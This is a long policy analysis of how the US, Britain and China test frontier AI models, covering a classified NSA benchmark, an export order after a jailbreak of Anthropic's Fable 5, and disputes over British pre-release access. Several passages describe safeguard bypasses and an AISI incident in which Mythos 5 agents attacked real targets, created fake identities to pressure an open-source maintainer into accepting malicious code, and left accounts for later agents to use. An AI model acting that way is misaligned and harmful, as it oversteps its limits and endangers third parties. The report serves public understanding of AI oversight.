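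The order's 30 days count back from the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives the model to selected banks and utilities a month before its public launch, the government could start testing about 60 days before the public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days' access still complies with the order. AISI's full testing schedule would barely fit into 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

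Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a new model. That wording limits only Section 3, and Section 5 adds that the order does not impair agencies' existing legal powers. The limit matters because, ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement under export law. The letter hardly fits the spirit of the order, but it doesn't contradict the text.

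### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results within the government.

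Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models, including its evaluation of DeepSeek, help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would allow CAISI to withhold dangerous details, as AISI does.

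The pause lasted longer than the 60 days the order gave the agencies. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. At least one of its findings reached the public through Britain in July, when AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Other governments had no comparable source for CAISI's work on American models, which they mostly need to know about.

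### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the text with a larger group of companies the next day. Many observers had expected the White House to publish the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. It did not. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

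People briefed on the meetings have told outsiders some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. The models must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the text doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part in the review, so no single office runs it.

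Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. If companies do this, the American tests will cover roughly the model that the public gets, and the results would be more useful to a partner allowed to see them.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. An ally can test these models most easily on its own because it needs nobody's permission. To test closed models, it depends on the developer and, as the June export order showed, on the American government.

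It is unclear how much testing has happened under the framework. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

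### What American law requires

No federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for government testing, or requires CAISI or the NSA to test a model that an ally has already tested. CAISI and AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so American officials could already use British results in their own decisions.

Two proposals that Transformer describes would change less than their names suggest. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing work into law and authorise $20 million for it. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and require frontier developers to hire a licensed private auditor. CAISI would run the licensing,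 but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. As of July, the two representatives had not introduced the draft as a bill, and it had lost most of its Democratic support because of a clause overriding state laws.

A third proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. A law of that kind would let an American agency cite a legal duty to test. At present, an agency has to justify separate testing on grounds of national security or by what it would learn.

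### Why an ally cannot easily use a classified result

Suppose a British minister wants to know whether a new American model is dangerous, and the NSA has made no announcement about it. The minister can infer almost nothing from this, because the director may have judged the model to be below the threshold, the developer may never have submitted it, or it may be an open model that the framework excludes. If the NSA tells Britain that the model is covered, the minister learns that it scored above the threshold on some test of hacking ability, but not by how much or how hard the test was.

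The EU's threshold is much easier for outsiders to use than the American one, a contrast that Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* also draws. Another government can apply the EU's threshold itself, but it can't apply the American one, which depends on a secret test of actual hacking. That test may well be better than the EU's measure, the amount of computing behind a model, which is a crude guide to danger.

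Translating a British result into American terms is no easier. The later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the NSA's benchmark had 100 tasks and a threshold of 40 (both numbers are invented), nobody outside the American system could say whether the British result corresponds to 20 completed tasks or 70.

To find out, someone would have to run both tests on the same few models and see whether the scores rise together. American officials could do much of this alone, because they can compare AISI's public reports with their own secret scores, but AISI would need the NSA to share its scores. Classification therefore makes it harder for Britain to rely on American tests than for the United States to rely on British ones.

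Secrecy doesn't rule out all sharing. American agencies can clear a classified document for release to named foreign governments, and they routinely share intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EU has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007. A cleared official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could in principle read the whole benchmark but could not show it to uncleared colleagues at AISI.

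It is unknown whether allies will get even this much. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process could tell whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to Axios's requests.

### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. The questions could also reveal which kinds of attack worry the government most and which weaknesses it knows about. The NSA has another reason for secrecy because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency has been trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American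 military networks and to see how well the models find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A benchmark that drew on this work could show those countries where to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

The same facts could make an ally cautious. An agency that wants to use a model for its own operations may judge the model's dangers differently from one that only wants to protect the public. The NSA's measurements may still be right, but an ally would want to see the scores separately from the agency's conclusion.

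These reasons are much weaker for the framework, because publishing the rules on confidentiality, the length of a review or the criteria for trusted partners would not help anyone cheat on a test. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold them "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Customers also lose out because, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, they won't know which tests a model went through, what counted as a pass, or how it compares with other models.

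The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a more technical objection: the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

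This seems a sensible compromise, and it shows that a classified test can have outside reviewers. A cleared team from AISI could do a similar job. If the NSA accepted American reviewers but refused British ones, it would need a reason other than keeping the test from the public.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for selected partners, but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so that a small gap in the classifiers would be less likely to expose anything dangerous.

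Researchers at Amazon then got around the filters by phrasing requests in a certain way. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the government's point of contact for Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

On 12 June, Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost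 access to Mythos 5 as a result.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that its source was highly credible. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but several of the models were publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim.

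The government's concern was still reasonable in principle. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, they would have something close to Mythos 5. The main question is whether Amazon's method unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities or only harmless ones close to them, and Anthropic's comparison suggests the latter.

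British testers had already found ways around the safeguards before the release. According to Fable 5's documentation, as CNAS describes it, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Washington issued no export order in response to this finding, but it issued one within three days of the release in response to Amazon's warning. The two methods of getting around the safeguards may have differed in severity. But Washington had access to a partner's evidence, in a published document, that the safeguards could fail, and it doesn't appear to have acted on it.

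CAISI's test results also seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that the centre had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and that officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. A foreign government could therefore not have predicted Washington's decision from CAISI's evaluation.

### From protest to withdrawal

Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the European Commission objected within two days to an order that locked Europeans out of Anthropic's best models. The Commission could do little more, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August and would not have covered American export decisions anyway.

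On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained blocked, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners.

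Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the method that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. But it also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

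This test would have been valuable to an allied government deciding whether to let its agencies use Fable 5. But CAISI had been told not to publish, so outsiders had only the developer's one-sentence account. They could not tell how many attacks the researchers had tried, how long they had worked, or whether they had used AISI's methods. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is also harder to understand why the government had needed to shut the model down.

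The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in exchange for commitments from Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had received no such order, but it had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said this should not become the long-term default.

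Two of the leading developers had accepted a government role in their releases within a month of an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Their cooperation was formally voluntary, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product would probably hesitate to refuse.

### The legal grounds and the doubts about them

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 12 June relied on two legal provisions. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

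Mayer Brown identifies three weaknesses in this reasoning:

- **The model as technology.** Export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, but never the model itself.
- **Remote use as an export.** Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.
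- **The worldwide reach.** The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. The letter applied it to every foreign person, including a Canadian accountant or a British government tester.

The last point matters most to allies. The department could plausibly argue that Chinese or Russian intelligence would want Fable 5, but it would find it much harder to explain why that risk justified cutting off the British institute that had helped find the model's weaknesses.

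Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department often sends such private letters about computer chips for China, but had never sent one so broad. The article also raises the question of why only Anthropic received one. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. The letter was not public at the time, so outsiders could not settle the question.

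Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls before a court had much time to examine them, and did not concede that they had been unlawful. Allies therefore have to plan for the possibility that it will use the same powers again.

### What the shutdown means for governments that depend on access

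A government can lose access to a model even if it is on good terms with both the developer and Washington. The letter made no exception for allied testers, so under its terms AISI would have needed a licence to keep using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even for safety work that benefited the United States.

Legal powers over the developer would not have helped much. If the AI Office had already had its later powers in June and had used them to demand access to Mythos 5, Anthropic might have faced an EU fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. The Commission could perhaps have avoided this conflict, for instance by testing in the United States with American staff, but that would have been close to relying on a partner.

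A government can keep its test results after it loses access to a model. When the shutdown began, AISI still had whatever it had learned about Fable 5's safeguards, and could have shared it with other governments if its agreement with Anthropic allowed it. An ally with those findings could at least have judged for itself whether Amazon's bypass sounded unusual. This is a reason to share results early, before anyone has a reason to restrict them, although the findings do go out of date.

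The episode is also a reason for governments to keep some testing expertise of their own. During the shutdown, foreign officials had to choose between Anthropic's account and the administration's without seeing the evidence. Staff who had attacked similar safeguards would have been better able to judge which account was right. But a government needs only a modest team for this, and the team could maintain its skills by working on open models and taking part in joint tests, without repeating every American evaluation.

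A common scale for jailbreaks would make it easier for one government to use another's judgement. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. CNAS proposes a similar scale for the American government, and also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. If Washington had done this in June and shown allies the scores, the allies could have disputed a specific score.

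Allies could also ask in advance for a standing exemption that would let AISI, ENISA and similar bodies continue testing during a dispute, under the same security rules as American partners. The letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, so the department can write narrow exemptions. The US government might reasonably refuse if it feared leaks from a particular laboratory, but a blanket refusal would be hard to justify for institutes that already hold unprotected models.

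The trend so far seems to favour American testers. After the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and substantial computing power. It made no equivalent promise to other governments in that announcement. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September British testers did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release.

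## Britain: the AI Security Institute and the American request to test first

Britain's AI Security Institute often gets American models before the public does, but it has no legal right to them. According to CEPA, it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos Preview. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British newspaper reported that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. The two governments were arguing about who should see a new model and when, not about whose tests are better.

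### A research organisation without legal powers

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within Britain's science and technology department. No statute gives it power over companies, so it can't order a developer to provide a model, fine one that refuses or stop a release. In July 2024 the Labour government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but when the dispute began two years later the institute still needed their consent to test their models.

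Companies agree partly because the tests are useful to them. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The institute also hired senior people from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped the companies trust it. But a company can withdraw its consent at any time, and its own government can pressure it to do so.

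AISI works closely with the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises it on the simulated networks it uses to test how well AI models can hack. Because AISI belongs to a civilian department, it can publish much of what it finds, unlike the NSA. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is therefore unlikely that the United States made its September request out of a general distrust of Britain's ability to keep secrets.

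### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. When the government founded it in 2023, its programme covered dangerous skills such as hacking and weapons development, the security of AI systems, loss of human control, and harms to society, including biased outputs and discrimination. Kyle's department announced that the renamed institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also run a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

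The institute kept more of its old work than its new name suggests, and the main subject it dropped is bias. It still studies loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists AISI evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning). AISI researchers have also continued some work on AI's effects on society, including 2025 experiments with about 77,000 participants on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

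This widened the gap between what British tests cover and what the EU's AI Office has to cover, but it brought the institute closer to CAISI, which received a similar list of priorities four months later. Britain and the United States now test for largely the same dangers, so neither can easily argue that the other's tests leave out what it most needs to know.

### The testing incident of July 2026

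Two months before the dispute, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at simulated hacking challenges. The testers had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of the attempts, an AI agent took action against real people or organisations.

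AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 9 of the 10 runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in. That rate probably overstates how often an isolated run would go wrong, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

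AISI accepts part of the blame. Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people and wasn't monitoring the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

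### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without British testing. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not examine before release, according to ITPro, which cites the *Financial Times*. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names one outside tester, METR, a research organisation in California.

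It is well established that AISI did not have access to the model. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed people, and the Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

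Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is less clear. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI got to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review. The July incident may have played a part, because Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests in response. If so, the pause also kept AISI from checking whether the new model behaved better. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

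The other explanation is pressure from Washington. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model, and that it aimed to make American systems secure before partners received the models.

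A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both officials were unnamed, but they worked for governments on opposite sides of the dispute, so the request was probably real. Stan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment and that the White House did not reply to questions. Other press coverage adds little independent evidence. For example, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the original report.

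The official's claim about a standing policy is harder to accept. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement in April. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, includes British evaluations, though Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without any two days earlier. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra would fit the policy if American agencies had finished testing both models before AISI began, but no public evidence shows that they had. The request may also have reached Anthropic before it reached OpenAI.

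Accounts differ on how much pressure the companies faced. Most describe a request, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. None of the accounts cites a law compelling the companies to comply. But in June the US government had used export law to cut off foreigners from two Anthropic models, so Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously. CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said the administration was also already deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary.

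Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the connection. By the time the story appeared, AISI could have used these models as an ordinary customer, but only with their safeguards on.

### The British response and the reversal

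British ministers seem to have worked mostly in private. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that Reuters asked representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate answer. At that point, the claim that access had been restored depended on one newspaper's report.

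Narayan was due to argue in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Butcher reports that the minister also planned to announce amendments to a cybersecurity bill, which would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for operators of critical infrastructure. These rules could help Britain respond to attacks, but they would not give AISI a right of access to any model.

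Better evidence of the reversal came in November. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, and the outline of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's system card includes a section on testing by AISI. Mowshowitz published the commentary two days after the announcement, so AISI had very probably received the model before its release. The section is in the chapter on alignment, so it is not evidence that AISI also tested the model's hacking skills.

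AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, and published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

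The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so OpenAI was clearly cooperating with AISI. The date of the results does not show whether this cooperation began before the model's release. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which suggests it had no comparable result for Mythos 5.2.

### The American case for going first

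A model that is good at hacking can find unrepaired software flaws. If American defenders get the model first, they can fix some of those flaws before anyone else learns of them. Delaying access for others also limits how many laboratories hold an unprotected version that could leak or escape the testers' control.

AISI's incident is good evidence for this last concern. Suppose that each series of tests on an unprotected model has a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of reaching a real target. With three independent testers, the chance of at least one incident rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Governments that rely on one another's tests avoid some of this risk.

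But American testers face this risk too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had similar incidents in their own tests. Testers can also reduce the risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes later British tests in which the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source projects. The projects were simulated this time, so AISI could study the same kind of behaviour without putting anyone outside at risk.

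Protecting American systems doesn't justify much of a delay for AISI either. British and American organisations run much of the same software, so if AISI finds a flaw and reports it to the manufacturer, American users get the fix too. By the time of Politico's report, American organisations had also had Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks, and Anthropic was already offering the public Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had found no critical way around those safeguards, but anyone who found one would have gained many of the abilities that AISI was not allowed to test.

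Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a state could steal a model from its developer even if AISI never had access to it. Giving AISI access would still add some risk, though much less if the model stayed on the developer's servers and the testers used it remotely.

The official's remark about American companies is a separate argument. A government can reasonably want to be the first to know about a powerful technology that its own companies have built. But that reason would apply equally to a harmless model, so it doesn't show that British testing is dangerous. Britain could make a similar claim about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

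### The British case for testing before release

Developers can change safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but the public has the weaker version until they do. Testing before release avoids this. SecureBio, a private biosecurity organisation, describes a recent example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received early versions of the model on 26 October and found that one of them, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. It reported its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. After the change, the model refused every such request.

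The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so OpenAI was strengthening a second layer of defence. Strengthening it is still valuable because someone may eventually get past the filters.

SecureBio's work shows that outside testing before release is useful, but it doesn't show that a British government body has to do it. AISI needs to add something that American testers would miss. Its quick jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests it can. Searching for jailbreaks is open-ended, so a second skilled team will often try something the first did not. Measuring whether a model can break into a given network is more repeatable, so a second team adds less.

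Britain also argues that its own systems face the same attacks. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure.

This is a good reason for Britain to have the information early, but Britain could get some of it from the United States, since network attacks work in much the same way in both countries. If the NSA gave GCHQ its scores and methods in confidence, the NCSC could base a warning on them. Early access also does not guarantee an early warning. AISI had evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment by 3 September but did not publish the model's Zero Energy results until 1 December.

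Britain's objection to relying on American tests of hacking skills depends mostly on how much Washington will share. As long as American results stay secret, Britain has nothing to rely on while it waits. Britain would have a reason to test safeguards before release even if Washington shared everything, because its testers might find weaknesses the Americans missed while the developer could still fix them.

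### A right to test first and a right to test alone

If American agencies have a right to test first, AISI has to wait but can still test a model before its public release. If they have a right to test alone, AISI gets the model only after release, or never. The official who spoke to Politico described the first arrangement, but the Mythos 5.1 case was closer to the second. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, and AISI apparently still didn't have it more than three weeks later.

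Whether AISI would have enough time to test after an American head start depends on the length of the head start and the release date. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after it first got access to the model, and OpenAI released the model 11 days after that. If SecureBio had needed to wait two weeks for American agencies, it would have received the model on 9 November. At the same pace, it would have reported its findings on 13 November and received the updated versions on 20 November, three days after the public launch. A one-week head start would have left time for the updates before launch. AISI's full programme of expert testing takes several weeks, so it would need a shorter American head start or a later release.

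The American testing framework could accommodate both governments. If AISI counted as one of the "other trusted partners" in the June 2026 order, it could start testing when the federal agencies' 30 days ended. American agencies would still go first, and if the developer left enough time between the release to partners and the public release, it could act on British findings before the public had access.

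The stated aim of securing American systems does not suit this arrangement, because that work has no clear end date. Organisations can spend months or years repairing their software after a test finishes, and by then the developer may have released another model. Asking AISI to wait until American systems are secure could therefore delay its tests indefinitely. A fixed head start of a week would address most of the American concern. So would simultaneous testing, if AISI agreed to report any flaw in American infrastructure to Washington first. If the White House rejected both options, it would be hard to believe that it only wanted to go first.

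It is unclear whether American agencies still get a head start after the October reversal. According to The Straits Times, developers can now give AISI early access without going against the administration, but the White House could withdraw this permission before the next release. A British law on access would have the same weakness as the EU's powers, since Washington could still forbid a company to comply. Britain would probably gain more from a written agreement with the United States that set the length of any head start and let AISI see the American results.

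## China's mandatory tests and the American evaluation of DeepSeek

China and the United States mostly test for different dangers, whereas Britain and the United States test for similar ones. China's compulsory assessment of public AI services mostly covers what a model says, and political statements come first on its list of risks. CAISI also tested for political statements when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, but it counted agreement with the Chinese government as a fault. Neither government could use the other's results on that subject, however much they trusted each other. They have less reason to ignore each other's results on the tests that have little to do with politics, such as whether an attacker can take control of a model.

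### What a Chinese provider has to show

The legal basis for China's mandatory tests is a set of Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values". Article 17 requires anyone who offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. The Measures do not apply to models never offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore build a model with dangerous hacking capabilities and use it internally without having to test it under these rules.

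The Measures set no pass mark. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the technical requirements as supporting documents that make the Measures more specific. An early version, from February 2024, appears in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and addresses providers that assess their own services. The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. A standards catalogue, which gives its English title as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, lists it as recommended rather than compulsory. The assessment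 is still compulsory, so a provider that ignored the standard would have to satisfy the regulator another way. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
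| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example on medical matters | 20 |

The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to mark, and at least 1,000 for an automated check with keywords or classifiers. On each check, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

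This is less strict than it sounds. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 400 on core values, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 200 of them. A model could get half of those wrong and still reach 90 per cent if it made no other mistakes.

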